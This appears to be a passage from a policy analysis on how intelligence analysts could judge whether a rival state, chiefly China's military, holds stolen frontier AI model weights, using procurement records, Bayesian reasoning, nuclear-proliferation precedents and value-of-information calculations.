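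The paper is mild evidence that the unit had no stolen copy of GPT-3.5, because it could have run a stolen copy inside the military network instead of training a substitute.

### What the army asks to buy

When the PLA wants something that isn't too secret, it often publishes a request for proposals so that companies can bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests and a language model to translate them, then read many themselves, referring back to the Chinese text.

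The PLA wanted AI for detecting ships and submarines, recognising faces, making deepfakes and advising commanders, among many other uses. Most budgets were small, and many deadlines were only three to six months away, so Probasco and colleagues think many projects were trials. They can't tell which projects led to anything the PLA adopted.

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, PLA units began asking for the company's models by name in procurement documents. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of these documents from a six-month period. The PLA's procurement website posts about 25,000 notices a day, or 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred such documents would be one in 45,000 notices.

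Taiwan News reported that Reuters found about a dozen DeepSeek tenders from 2025. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

The table gives examples from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and from a report by two House committees. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the committees' report.

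| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, analysis of flight paths | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
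| January 2026 | Servers for a command system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Tools for writing software and building agents, without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek | IANS |

The May 2026 request is probably the most interesting for a defender. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot and MiniMax trained their models on Claude's answers, some of Claude's capability could end up on an isolated Chinese military network. But whether the PLA installed those models is unknown. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

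The number of procurement notices may not match the number of systems. The requests for cyber ranges in March 2025 and July 2026 both call for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". They may be for two ranges, or one unit may have copied another's wording or repeated a failed purchase.

A model's name can mislead too. DeepSeek's only well-known model with 70 billion parameters is a version of Llama that the company trained on R1's answers. So the laboratory that asked for "DeepSeek-70B" probably wanted this modified American model, which it could download legally.

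The procurement requests suggest that most of the PLA has nothing better than the models Chinese companies publish. They don't rule out that a few units have a stolen model, because a state keeping such a model secret would still let its other units buy DeepSeek.

Police tenders and articles describe similar ambitions, including video surveillance that predicts trouble. But Cheung and Lau found that most police projects were still pilots, and that officers used DeepSeek mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

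Contractors' advertising is less reliable than tenders because sellers exaggerate. Haver warns about this, but her judgment that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek for intelligence work relies on one contractor's claim to have supplied it.

### Companies, code, people and buildings

Contract notices name the winners, and company registers show who owns them. CSET examined 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the Chinese military and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. Those suppliers had won 764 contracts. According to Cheung and Lau, one large DeepSeek contract went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that may work on classified projects and builds its computers mainly around Huawei chips. A company like this could plausibly host a stolen model, so an intelligence agency might use these records to decide where to look for human sources.

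China also keeps a public register of generative AI services, which had 302 entries in January 2025, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). The registration rules apply only to services offered to the public, so a ministry could use a stolen model internally without registering it.

Code repositories can show which models engineers are working with. Running a model on unfamiliar chips often requires changes to published software, and engineers sometimes share those changes. The Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's Pangu code suggested that its engineers had worked with Qwen. Some projects also list their users, as Shanghai AI Laboratory has done for institutions whose staff use its image-recognition software.

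Job advertisements have helped to expose Chinese hackers. In 2020 an anonymous group called Intrusion Truth noticed that several little-known companies on the island of Hainan were advertising for people with hacking skills and listing the same contact details. The next year American prosecutors said that one of them, Hainan Xiandun, was a front for the Ministry of State Security. Intrusion Truth found the link because the companies had to tell applicants what skills they needed and how to apply.

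The risk-analysis company Exiger found that some of DeepSeek's researchers had earlier ties to PLA-affiliated laboratories and defence universities, according to FDD (2025). Researchers' careers are easy to trace, but such ties are hard to interpret because defence universities train many engineers, and some will naturally end up at a successful AI company.

Direct contact with the military is stronger evidence. The House committees reported that people associated with a cyber-intelligence bureau of the PLA had repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters, most recently in August. According to IANS, the committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

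Company and planning records also help analysts find data centres. In June 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, published a survey of 207 Chinese AI data centres. According to The Washington Times (2025), the survey lists the centres' addresses, operational status, computing capacity and main stakeholders. One is an underwater site off Hainan that supports DeepSeek-based assistants and can handle about 7,000 conversations a second. Strider found that the site's main stakeholders had ties to the Chinese military and government.

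Satellite analysts could use the survey to choose which sites to photograph, and it shows which sites belong to companies with military connections. But operators have commercial reasons to advertise a DeepSeek assistant, not a stolen model.

### What might point to a stolen model

A laboratory that trains a strong model normally has a history of papers, smaller models and disappointing early versions. A strong model from an organisation with no such history might be stolen. Recorded Future reports that Tsinghua University had 643 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, from 2021 to 2024, while an academy belonging to a Chinese state-owned missile maker had nine and China Telecom had two.

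In 2024 China Telecom announced that it had trained a model with 1 trillion parameters on Chinese chips. Any large model from the company would look suspicious by this measure, but a rich company can build one by hiring experienced people or working with another laboratory. Companies also keep some of their best work secret, so the missing history may be on their own servers.

A rival's technical choices could be more revealing if they matched a model whose design had never been public, though only the developer could recognise the match. One shared number, such as 94 layers, would be weak evidence because developers choose from a fairly narrow range. If two unrelated models had a one-in-ten chance of matching on each of five independent choices, they would match on all five once in 100,000 times. But engineers with similar chips and budgets tend to settle on similar combinations, so the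 true chance is higher. An odd choice with no technical benefit would be stronger evidence, but an engineer who changed employers could have brought the idea along.

A match between two models' vocabularies is evidence of theft only if the original was secret. A vocabulary is the list of tokens a model can read and write. It often has more than 100,000 entries in a fixed order, so nobody would reproduce one by accident, but it may have been copied from a public source. Alibaba, for example, built the vocabulary of its first Qwen models on one that OpenAI had published.

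Job advertisements could also reveal that a rival is using a stolen model. Suppose a Chinese ministry's contractor advertises for engineers to run a model with 2 trillion parameters on a closed network. A few years ago this would have stood out, because there was no obvious Chinese model of that size to run. Since July 2026, however, the contractor could have downloaded Kimi K3, which is larger. As public models improve, fewer job advertisements will suggest that a model was acquired illicitly.

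Purchases raise the same problem. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s in May 2025 needed only about three to run the two models it named. It may have wanted the rest for further training, which takes several times as much memory as running a model, for its electromagnetic modelling, or as spare capacity. All 16 together could also hold a stolen model with 2 trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, but theft is a far less likely explanation.

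In a large enough set of documents, some will look odd by chance. If one in 500 of CSET's 9,000 requests had an unexplained feature like this, an analyst would have 18 leads, and quite possibly none would involve a stolen model. Such a lead could justify asking an agency to check its intercepts or human sources, but not making a public accusation.

### DeepSeek as a test of the method

Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had not expected DeepSeek's success in January 2025, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. These officials had access to far more than public documents.

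Before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI told American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI recalled in The Washington Times. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. OpenAI's estimate was about right, but it had expected an American laboratory to catch up first.

The Cipher Brief argues that there were warning signs about DeepSeek. From 2023, Chinese media published admiring profiles of the company that described its ambition to build human-level AI and its "massive" office of 1,950 square metres. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs.

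These signs look stronger in hindsight than they did then. Many Chinese start-ups had ambitions and flattering press coverage, and being in Hangzhou did not distinguish a company from the city's other AI companies. An analyst who followed up every company with such signs would have had very many to investigate.

DeepSeek's own publications were much better evidence. In February 2024 it described the reinforcement-learning method it later used to train R1. In May it released V2, whose design greatly reduced the memory needed to run a large model. In November, two months before R1, it released a public preview of its reasoning model. Anyone who read the papers and tried the preview could have seen that the company was close.

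Some people noticed DeepSeek early. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about the company, and Pentagon employees were reportedly using DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024. Stanford HAI says that close observers had followed the company from early on, but that people in the wider American debate did not expect its success. They missed it mostly through inattention, since the information was public and a few specialists had understood it.

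Better organisation might help with this. The Cipher Brief criticises the heavy bureaucracy intelligence officers face before they can talk to experts at American companies. The House intelligence bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to report each agency's spending and staffing for open-source intelligence to Congress, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*.

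DeepSeek's publications would also have helped an analyst judge whether it had stolen R1. They showed a year of steady progress towards the model, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden theft, and DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone could compare them with their own. The analyst could not have told from the papers whether DeepSeek had also trained on answers from OpenAI's models, because a company can leave that out.

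Having underestimated DeepSeek, American officials may now be too ready to believe that China has hidden capabilities. Recorded Future compares fears about Chinese AI to the Cold War "missile gap", when American leaders had poor information about Soviet missiles until satellites gave them better data in 1961.

### Shrinking access and false trails

China has made its public documents harder to access from abroad. In 2023 CNKI, the country's largest database of academic papers, cut off foreign universities from some of its collections, and some company databases also restricted foreign users. Press reports at the time said that American think tanks' studies of Chinese military technology, including CSET's, had helped prompt the restrictions.

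The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers withhold the references because the documents are sensitive, though they invite readers to contact them with questions. Withholding the references protects what access remains, but most readers have to take the quotations on trust. Haver links to archived copies of articles from the PLA's newspaper, so readers can check them even if the originals disappear.

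The PLA publishes procurement requests partly to attract companies that have never worked with it. Those companies need to know what it wants, so hiding every request would make them harder to recruit. A stolen model is easier to hide because the PLA wouldn't need anyone to bid to supply it. It could order the servers to run the model under a vague description or use some it already had.

Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not public, which limits what outsiders can learn about the models' capabilities.

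Chinese counterintelligence could also plant false documents. Haver warns that generative AI makes it easier to produce fakes that mislead Western analysts. A state with a stolen model could invent a development history for it by publishing a technical report about a training run that never took place. The rest of the history would be harder to fake, because a real project also involves earlier models that people have used, chip purchases, and engineers who remember the work.

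## How should conflicting signs be combined into a judgment?

Suppose a laboratory in a rival state has no history of strong models, then releases one far better than anything it has made before. Satellite analysts can't find the training run that should have produced it. A contractor is hiring engineers to run a very large model on a closed network, and the new model writes a lot like Claude. Each sign has innocent explanations, and some of the signs may share one, so an analyst has to judge how strong the evidence is as a whole.

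### Explanations for a sudden advance

The laboratory may have made the advance on its own, through good research or with chips that nobody had counted. It may have distilled an American model, stolen its weights, or stolen only the methods behind it. It may also have done several of these things.

Stolen methods get the least public attention. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), studies the theft of new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some, such as a better architecture or a new way of cleaning data, improve training. Others improve a finished model or make it cheaper to run.

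A thief can take a method without copying a file, because some of the most important methods are simple enough to explain in a conversation. The experts RAND consulted thought that human spying and careless staff gave attackers at every skill level a good chance of stealing them. The former Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2024 allegedly took know-how about data centres, which is closer to stealing methods than to stealing weights.

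A rival can use stolen weights immediately, but it needs chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen method, which can improve every model it trains afterwards. Because the rival does its own training run and produces its own weights, stealing a method looks much like good research, and comparing the weights with the victim's finds no match. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a subtle training trick may be practically invisible from outside.

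Measurements of computing power don't help much in telling whether a rival stole a method or developed it. A stolen method equal to a year of progress in algorithms would cut the computing power a rival needs to about a third, but so would a year of the rival's own research. To tell the two apart, an analyst would normally need an intercept, a human source or an odd design choice taken from the original.

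The explanations also overlap. The RAND report attributes DeepSeek's success with little computing power partly to algorithmic innovations, and counts distillation among them. A thief can also study stolen weights to learn some of the developer's methods, then use those methods to train a new model. An analyst can avoid confusion by asking whether the rival holds the weights, and answering yes even if other explanations also apply.

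The table shows how well various signs fit each explanation on its own.

| Sign | Independent progress | Distillation | Stolen methods | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long record of papers and steadily better models | Well | Partly | Partly | Badly |
| No known training run large enough to explain the model | Partly | Well | Partly | Well |
| False accounts that ask for training data | Badly | Well | Badly | Badly |
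| Writing that closely resembles the original's | Badly | Well | Badly | Well |
| The original's rare mistakes, even on subjects the accounts neglected | Badly | Badly | Badly | Well |
| An unpublished design quirk of the original | Badly | Badly | Well | Well |
| The correct reply to the developer's secret phrase | Badly | Badly | Badly | Well |

A sign that fits theft well is still weak evidence of theft if it fits another explanation equally well.

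### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns this comparison into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds: a probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The analyst starts with the odds of theft before seeing the signs and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each sign:

odds after = odds before × ratio for sign 1 × ratio for sign 2 × …

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a sign is if the rival holds the weights than if it doesn't. A ratio of 1 leaves the judgment unchanged, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against theft.

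Suppose the analyst starts at odds of 1 to 9 that the laboratory holds the weights. The missing training run has a ratio of 3, the lack of earlier strong models a ratio of 2, and the job advertisement a ratio of 1.5. All these numbers are invented. The result is:

1/9 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9/9 = 1

The odds are now even. The probability of theft has risen from 10 per cent to 25, then 40, then 50.

This multiplication works only if the signs are independent. Once the analyst knows whether the laboratory holds the weights, learning about one sign must not change the probability of another. The first two signs probably fail this test, because a very secretive laboratory would hide both its training runs and its earlier models. If secrecy explains both, the second sign adds nothing to the first, and together they count only as 3:

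1/9 × 3 × 1.5 = 4.5/9 = 1/2

The odds are then 1 to 2, a probability of one third.

Intelligence reports can have a common cause too. Two allied services may both report that an army is running a stolen model because they have the same informant. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, warns that an agency relying on an ally's information is one step removed from checking the source. It may therefore not realise that the ally's report and its own come from the same person.

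The likelihood ratios are mostly guesses. Researchers can measure how often a provenance test matches related and unrelated models, but nobody has a sample of thefts from which to measure how often thieves advertise for engineers. Repeating the calculation with other plausible values shows how much the guesses matter. If the three signs are independent, ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.2 give a 29 per cent probability of theft, while ratios of 4, 3 and 2 give 73 per cent.

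The starting odds matter just as much. An analyst who started at 1 to 99, because no such theft has ever come to light, would reach only 8 per cent with the original ratios. Two analysts who disagree about a case may agree about the evidence, so they should write down their starting odds before arguing about the case.

### A sign that fits both theft and distillation

A stolen copy and a distilled model would both show the resemblance to Claude, so the analyst has to consider the explanations separately. The table starts again from a 10 per cent probability of stolen weights and uses more invented numbers.

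| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of the resemblance if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | 10% | 80% | 19% |
| Distillation without stolen weights | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| Stolen methods | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Independent progress | 40% | 5% | 5% |

The resemblance nearly doubles the probability of stolen weights, but only because it makes independent progress and stolen methods much less likely. Distillation remains four times as probable as stolen weights, so more evidence of the same kind could not raise the probability of stolen weights above 20 per cent.

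An analyst who forgot about distillation would make the serious mistake of comparing 80 per cent with 5 per cent, which would give a likelihood ratio of 16 and raise the probability of theft from 10 to 64 per cent.

A sign that distinguishes between the two explanations is much stronger evidence. Suppose the model also repeats Claude's rare mistakes on subjects that the false accounts never asked about, and that this is eight times as probable with stolen weights as with any other explanation. The probability of stolen weights then rises from 19 to 65 per cent. That ratio of eight should be lower if the developer has probably missed some of the accounts.

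### What silence is worth

An agency that looks for a stolen model and finds nothing should lower its estimate of the probability of theft, but often only slightly. Suppose its estimate is 10 per cent, it would notice one theft in ten, and it never raises a false alarm. It would then find nothing in 90 per cent of cases with a theft and in all cases without one, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 10, and the probability falls to about 9 per cent. If it would notice eight thefts in ten, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 2 per cent.

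Silence from several sources counts for more if they would fail for different reasons. If five independent sources each had a one-in-ten chance of noticing a theft, silence from all five would lower the probability of theft from 10 per cent to about 6. But a closed military network could defeat ordinary intercepts, questions to the model and searches of public documents together. Their silence would then be worth little more than that of one source.

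An absence of signs is not evidence of inactivity if nobody was looking for them. Shortly before India's first nuclear test in May 1974, American intelligence thought the chances of a test over the next several years were about even. According to Hansen, analysts assumed that drilling at the test site was a search for water or perhaps oil. He attributes the surprise mainly to the low priority given to technical surveillance of India and to a shortage of inside information.

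### Hiding a theft, or pretending to have a stolen model

India got better at hiding its preparations for nuclear tests. In 1982 its foreign secretary discovered in Washington that the Americans knew about two planned tests, and the prime minister cancelled them. In 1995 American intelligence noticed new preparations, and the American ambassador and then President Clinton intervened. India probably learned from these episodes what American satellites could see.

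Before the nuclear tests of May 1998, Indian engineers buried cables, put up camouflage nets, and worked at night or when no satellite was overhead. They returned vehicles to the same places every morning. A senior adviser told the American embassy that no nuclear tests were planned. The tests surprised the US government, and the CIA apparently had no source who knew about them.

A rival with a stolen model could also hide the theft behind a lesser offence. If it kept using its false accounts, the developer could attribute any resemblance between the models to the answers obtained through them. A company that keeps paying for Claude's answers probably has no copy of Claude, but the payments are weaker evidence of this if an intelligence service may be directing the company.

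A state might instead pretend to have a stolen model, to seem stronger or to make a developer distrust its own staff. StratNews Global's *How North Korea Blinds U.S. Intelligence*, a summary of an analysis by Lauren Cho, describes how North Korea shows outsiders what it wants them to see and hides the rest. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had encouraged uncertainty about what weapons he had, partly to deter Iran.

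The possibility of a bluff can make striking evidence almost useless. Suppose an agency obtains a document in which a rival ministry boasts of running a stolen American model. The agency had a 10 per cent chance of finding such a document if the ministry has the model, and a 1 per cent chance, through some misunderstanding, if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 10. But if there was also a 5 per cent chance that a ministry without the model would plant the document, the ratio falls to 10/6, or about 1.7.

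The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Why Intelligence Fails* that knowing deception is possible makes accurate information less valuable. An analyst should therefore give most weight to signs that are hard to fake. Anyone can write a boastful document, but a rival that has never had access to an unreleased model can't produce its answers or give the correct reply to its secret phrase.

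### The record on foreign nuclear programmes

Without confirmed thefts of frontier models, nobody can check how well analysts judge such cases. The closest comparison is American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes, which were also technical projects that governments tried to hide.

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied American estimates of 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. Reed College, where Montgomery teaches, lists the final version as *Misestimation* (2014). According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. Koch reports in *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine article about the research, that the cases ran from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and that the United States overestimated nine of the 16, including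 Libya, North Korea and Iran.

The research attributed these mistakes mainly to policy. Montgomery observed that warnings about North Korea became more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s, and doubted that the country had a developed uranium enrichment programme. But in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant, so the warnings may have been at least partly right even if policy influenced them.

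Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion from government archives. Writing for Good Authority in 2018, he reported that American and British estimates during the Cold War were right well over 90 per cent of the time. He also reported that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The studies may differ partly because one counts individual estimates, which can include many easy ones, while the other counts countries, which gives each difficult programme much more weight.

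Some of the worst mistakes were underestimates. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, American agencies thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. That bomb closely followed an American design supplied by spies, so an estimate based only on Soviet science and industry would have put the date too late. Brookings (2016) says American estimates completely missed China's progress. But nuclear weapons have consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected.

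This record gives analysts a reason to ask who would welcome their conclusion. An administration that wants tighter export controls or a developer that wants its rivals cut off may welcome evidence of theft. A developer worried about its reputation would rather hear that the rival had only distilled its model. The record doesn't justify a simple correction, such as halving every alarming estimate.

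Fear of missing a threat can also distort estimates. CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes how analysts of the Soviet military sometimes leaned towards the most plausible worst case, because an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would only lead to excessive precautions. That reasoning is sensible when choosing precautions but not when estimating a probability. If an analyst raises the estimate out of caution, an official who is also cautious in acting on it will allow for the same fear a second time.

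Analysts can improve if they find out when they were wrong. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of whether countries intended to get nuclear weapons. In 1957 and 1958, six of the 14 forecasts made with complete certainty came true. From 1960 to 1966, 29 of 31 did, according to the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. Forecasts given a 75 per cent probability also improved, from six correct out of 17 to 25 out of 33.

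Miller attributes the improvement in forecasts to learning from early failures. New spy satellites are a less likely explanation because they mostly photographed countries other than those for which forecasts had improved.

Analysts will find it harder to learn from their judgments about stolen models, since the truth may never come out. According to *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (Friedman, 2014), American intelligence agencies haven't systematically scored the accuracy of their estimates even on easier subjects. Analysts could practise on related questions that do get answers, such as whether a laboratory will release a model by a certain date. Even a little practice may help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty.

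Direct access helps more than any of this. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, discusses why the Americans understood Germany's wartime nuclear programme better than the Soviet one. They became certain about Germany only when they gained access to the programme itself. For a stolen model, the equivalent would be a copy of the rival's model file.

### Probability and confidence

American intelligence agencies have rules for putting such judgments into words. ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives seven terms for probability: "almost no chance" (1–5 per cent), "very unlikely" (5–20), "unlikely" (20–45), "roughly even chance" (45–55), "likely" (55–80), "very likely" (80–95) and "almost certain" (95–99).

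Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for the judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the soundness of the reasoning. An analyst might give theft a one-in-three chance after years of good reporting, or after reading three ambiguous documents. The probability is the same, but the second estimate could soon change completely. ODNI therefore forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

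The directive also tells analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, and name developments that would change their minds. A judgment on the laboratory, using the probability of one third, might read:

> The laboratory is unlikely to hold the American model's weights (about a one-in-three chance). Confidence is low because the evidence is indirect and two of the three main signs may have the same cause. The judgment assumes that the laboratory did not train its model in a rented data centre abroad. Distillation, stolen methods or independent progress could each explain the advance instead. A correct reply to the developer's secret phrase would make theft of the weights almost certain, while records of a large enough training run would make it very unlikely.

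According to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, ICD 203 never defined confidence levels, agencies use different criteria for them, and "moderate" seems to have become the default. The paper also shows that confidence and likelihood can't be completely independent. It makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain and then admit to low confidence in that judgment, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty.

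Some public statements about Chinese AI companies are hard to interpret because they give a confidence level or a probability, but not both. Two House committees reported "moderate confidence" that military visits to Zhipu indicated a channel between the company and the military, but they didn't say how probable it was that the channel existed. The security agencies' phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" expresses a probability of 55 to 80 per cent if they used "likely" as ICD 203 defines it, but readers can't tell from the phrase how good the evidence is.

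Numbers help here because the verbal categories are broad. "Unlikely" covers both 21 and 44 per cent. An official who sees the word may stop reading, even though it could mean a one-in-three chance that a rival holds a frontier model, which is cause for concern.

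## When does knowing about a theft change what defenders should do?

Even an alarming estimate, such as a one-in-three chance that a rival holds a frontier model, may not change what a government does next, because some precautions make sense at almost any probability of theft and some responses would be reckless even at 80 per cent. Before paying for more intelligence, a government can estimate how much it would gain from knowing more.

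### What information is worth

Ronald Howard of Stanford University worked out the method in 1966. *The Value of Information in War* introduces it with the example of deciding whether to buy an umbrella. On a day with a 10 per cent chance of heavy rain, someone who goes out without an umbrella risks ruining a $500 suit, an average loss of $50. An umbrella costs $20, so buying one is the better choice. Someone with a perfect forecast would buy the umbrella only if rain was coming and would spend $2 on average, so the forecast is worth $18.

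The value of information is how much it reduces expected loss by letting someone choose after learning it instead of before. Information that would not change the decision therefore has no value for it, however accurate the information is. For example, someone who always carries an umbrella gains nothing from checking the forecast when deciding whether to take one.

The same reasoning applies to a stolen AI model. Suppose a developer finds spies in its network but can't tell whether they took the weights of its best model. To use invented numbers, the government expects a loss of 100 units if they did, and an emergency defence programme costing 10 units would cut that loss to 40. The programme saves 60 units if the spies took the weights and nothing if they didn't, so it is worth funding when the probability of theft is above 10/60, or one in six.

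The government should run the programme if the probability of theft is 20 per cent, because the average cost is then 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18, compared with 20 for doing nothing. If the government could find out for certain whether a theft had happened, it would run the programme only after a theft. The average cost would then be 0.2 × 50 = 10, so certainty is worth 18 − 10 = 8.

Real sources are less reliable. Suppose an agency's source reports 60 per cent of thefts and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases without a theft. The government runs the programme only if the source raises an alarm.

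| What happens | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, and the source reports it | 12% | 50 | 6.0 |
| Theft, but the source is silent | 8% | 100 | 8.0 |
| No theft, but a false alarm | 8% | 10 | 0.8 |
| No theft, and the source is silent | 72% | 0 | 0 |

The average cost is now 14.8, so the source is worth 3.2. The government shouldn't pay more than that unless the source also helps with other decisions.

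If the probability of theft is 50 per cent, the programme lowers the average cost from 50 to 30. Knowing for certain whether a theft had happened would still be worth 5, because the government could skip the programme half the time. But the source is now worth nothing, because the government should run the programme whatever the source reports. Even when the source is silent, the probability of theft is 31 per cent, and at that level the programme still lowers the average cost. If the government cancelled the programme whenever the source was silent, the average cost would rise to 35.5.

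| Probability of theft | Best choice without intelligence | Average cost | Value of certainty | Value of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Do nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | Do nothing | 10 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 16.7% | Either | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 20% | Run the programme | 18 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 30% | Run the programme | 22 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 50% | Run the programme | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | Run the programme | 46 | 1 | 0 |

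The source is useful only if the probability of theft is between about 3 and 31 per cent. Below that range, even an alarm from the source wouldn't justify the programme. The source is most useful at about 17 per cent, where the government would have no reason, without the source, to prefer running the programme to not running it.

As thefts become more likely, intelligence about them becomes more valuable to a defender who would do nothing until it discovered a theft, but a defender who is willing to act on suspicion needs confirmation less as the suspicion grows.

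A larger potential loss can have the same effect. If a theft would cause a loss of 1,000 and the programme would cut that to 400, still at a cost of 10, the programme would be worth running at any probability above one in 60. The source would then have no value once the probability passed about 4 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that officials would act on what they learned, but they don't always. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) describes a project that examined eight cases of nuclear proliferation to find out when intelligence had shaped policy and, when it hadn't, why. An agency can ask in advance which decisions a report might change, and if nobody can name one, the agency probably has better uses for the source.

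### Planning as if the theft has happened

A cautious planner might conclude that governments don't need intelligence about thefts. Since a theft may go unnoticed, governments could simply assume that rivals have every model and prepare for that. Cryptographers have long worked this way. They design ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key, so they don't need intelligence on whether it does.

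The argument is right about measures that are worth taking whether or not a model was stolen. For example, repairing the software flaws that a stolen model could find also protects against the rival's own models, models with public weights, and ordinary hackers.

The argument fails for measures that are expensive or that defenders can't keep up for long. If the real probability of theft is 5 per cent, a planner who assumes theft will run the programme in the example at an average cost of 12, when doing nothing would cost an average of 5. A power company might disconnect its control systems from the internet for a week, but it can't keep them disconnected for as long as a theft is possible.

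A planner who assumes a theft has happened must also guess which model the rival took, when, and for what use. Suppose the government knows that a rival has stolen a model and will use it either for cyberattacks or for designing weapons. The two uses are equally likely, and either would cause a loss of 100. The government has a separate programme for each, which costs 10 and cuts the loss to 40, but only if the rival chooses that use. Without more information, it should run both programmes, for a total cost of 20 + 40 = 60. If it knew the use, it would run only the matching programme, for a total of 10 + 40 = 50.

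Knowing the use is therefore worth 10, more than certainty about the theft was worth at any probability in the earlier example. If the government could staff only one programme and didn't know the use, it would choose the wrong programme half the time, at an average cost of 80. Knowing the use would then be worth 30.

Even where a measure is worth taking anyway, intelligence can show defenders where to begin. Suppose a government has to repair 1,000 computer systems and can manage 50 a month. If it repairs them in random order, the average system waits ten months. If an intercept shows that the rival is using the stolen model against 100 of these systems, all at electricity companies, the government can repair those first and finish them in two months.

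The table sorts some real decisions in this way.

| Decision | Worth taking without evidence of a theft? | What intelligence could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair flaws in important software | Yes | What the rival is attacking, which affects the order |
| Guard the next model better | Yes | How the thieves got in |
| Plant secret phrases in new models | Probably, if the models lose little quality | Almost none |
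| Disconnect vulnerable systems | No | Whether the rival is using the model for attacks, and on whom |
| Replace a model that government agencies rely on | No | Which model the rival has |
| Delay a release to look for an insider | No | When and how the theft happened |
| Change military plans | No | Whether the rival's army uses the model, and how well it works |
| Impose sanctions or retaliate | No | Who stole the model and who ordered it |

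A source that is worthless for one decision may be valuable for another. Suppose the theft also threatens a second loss of 100, and the only remedy costs 30 and would halve that loss. The remedy is worth using only if the probability of theft is above 60 per cent. At 50 per cent, the government wouldn't use it, but an alarm from the source would raise the probability to 86 per cent, and the government would then use it. The source is worth 4.5 for this decision, although it was worth nothing for the cheaper programme at the same probability.

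Intelligence agencies have tried to make such comparisons before. *A Value for Information*, an article by Oldham that the CIA released in 1996, asks whether knowing the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles is worth more than knowing the exact number of Soviet interceptors. Oldham thought the answers should help decide which collection systems to buy and how to use them.

If the theft of an AI model is unlikely, an agency should first try to find out whether it happened. Once a theft is probable, more evidence that the rival has the model will change few decisions, so the agency should concentrate on which model it is and what the rival does with it.

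### How warning time changes the value

Information about a theft loses value if it arrives late. The programme described earlier, which costs 10, prevents 60 per cent of whatever loss is still to come. If the loss of 100 builds up evenly over 20 months, after which the stolen model is outdated, each month of delay after a theft reduces the loss the programme prevents by 3.

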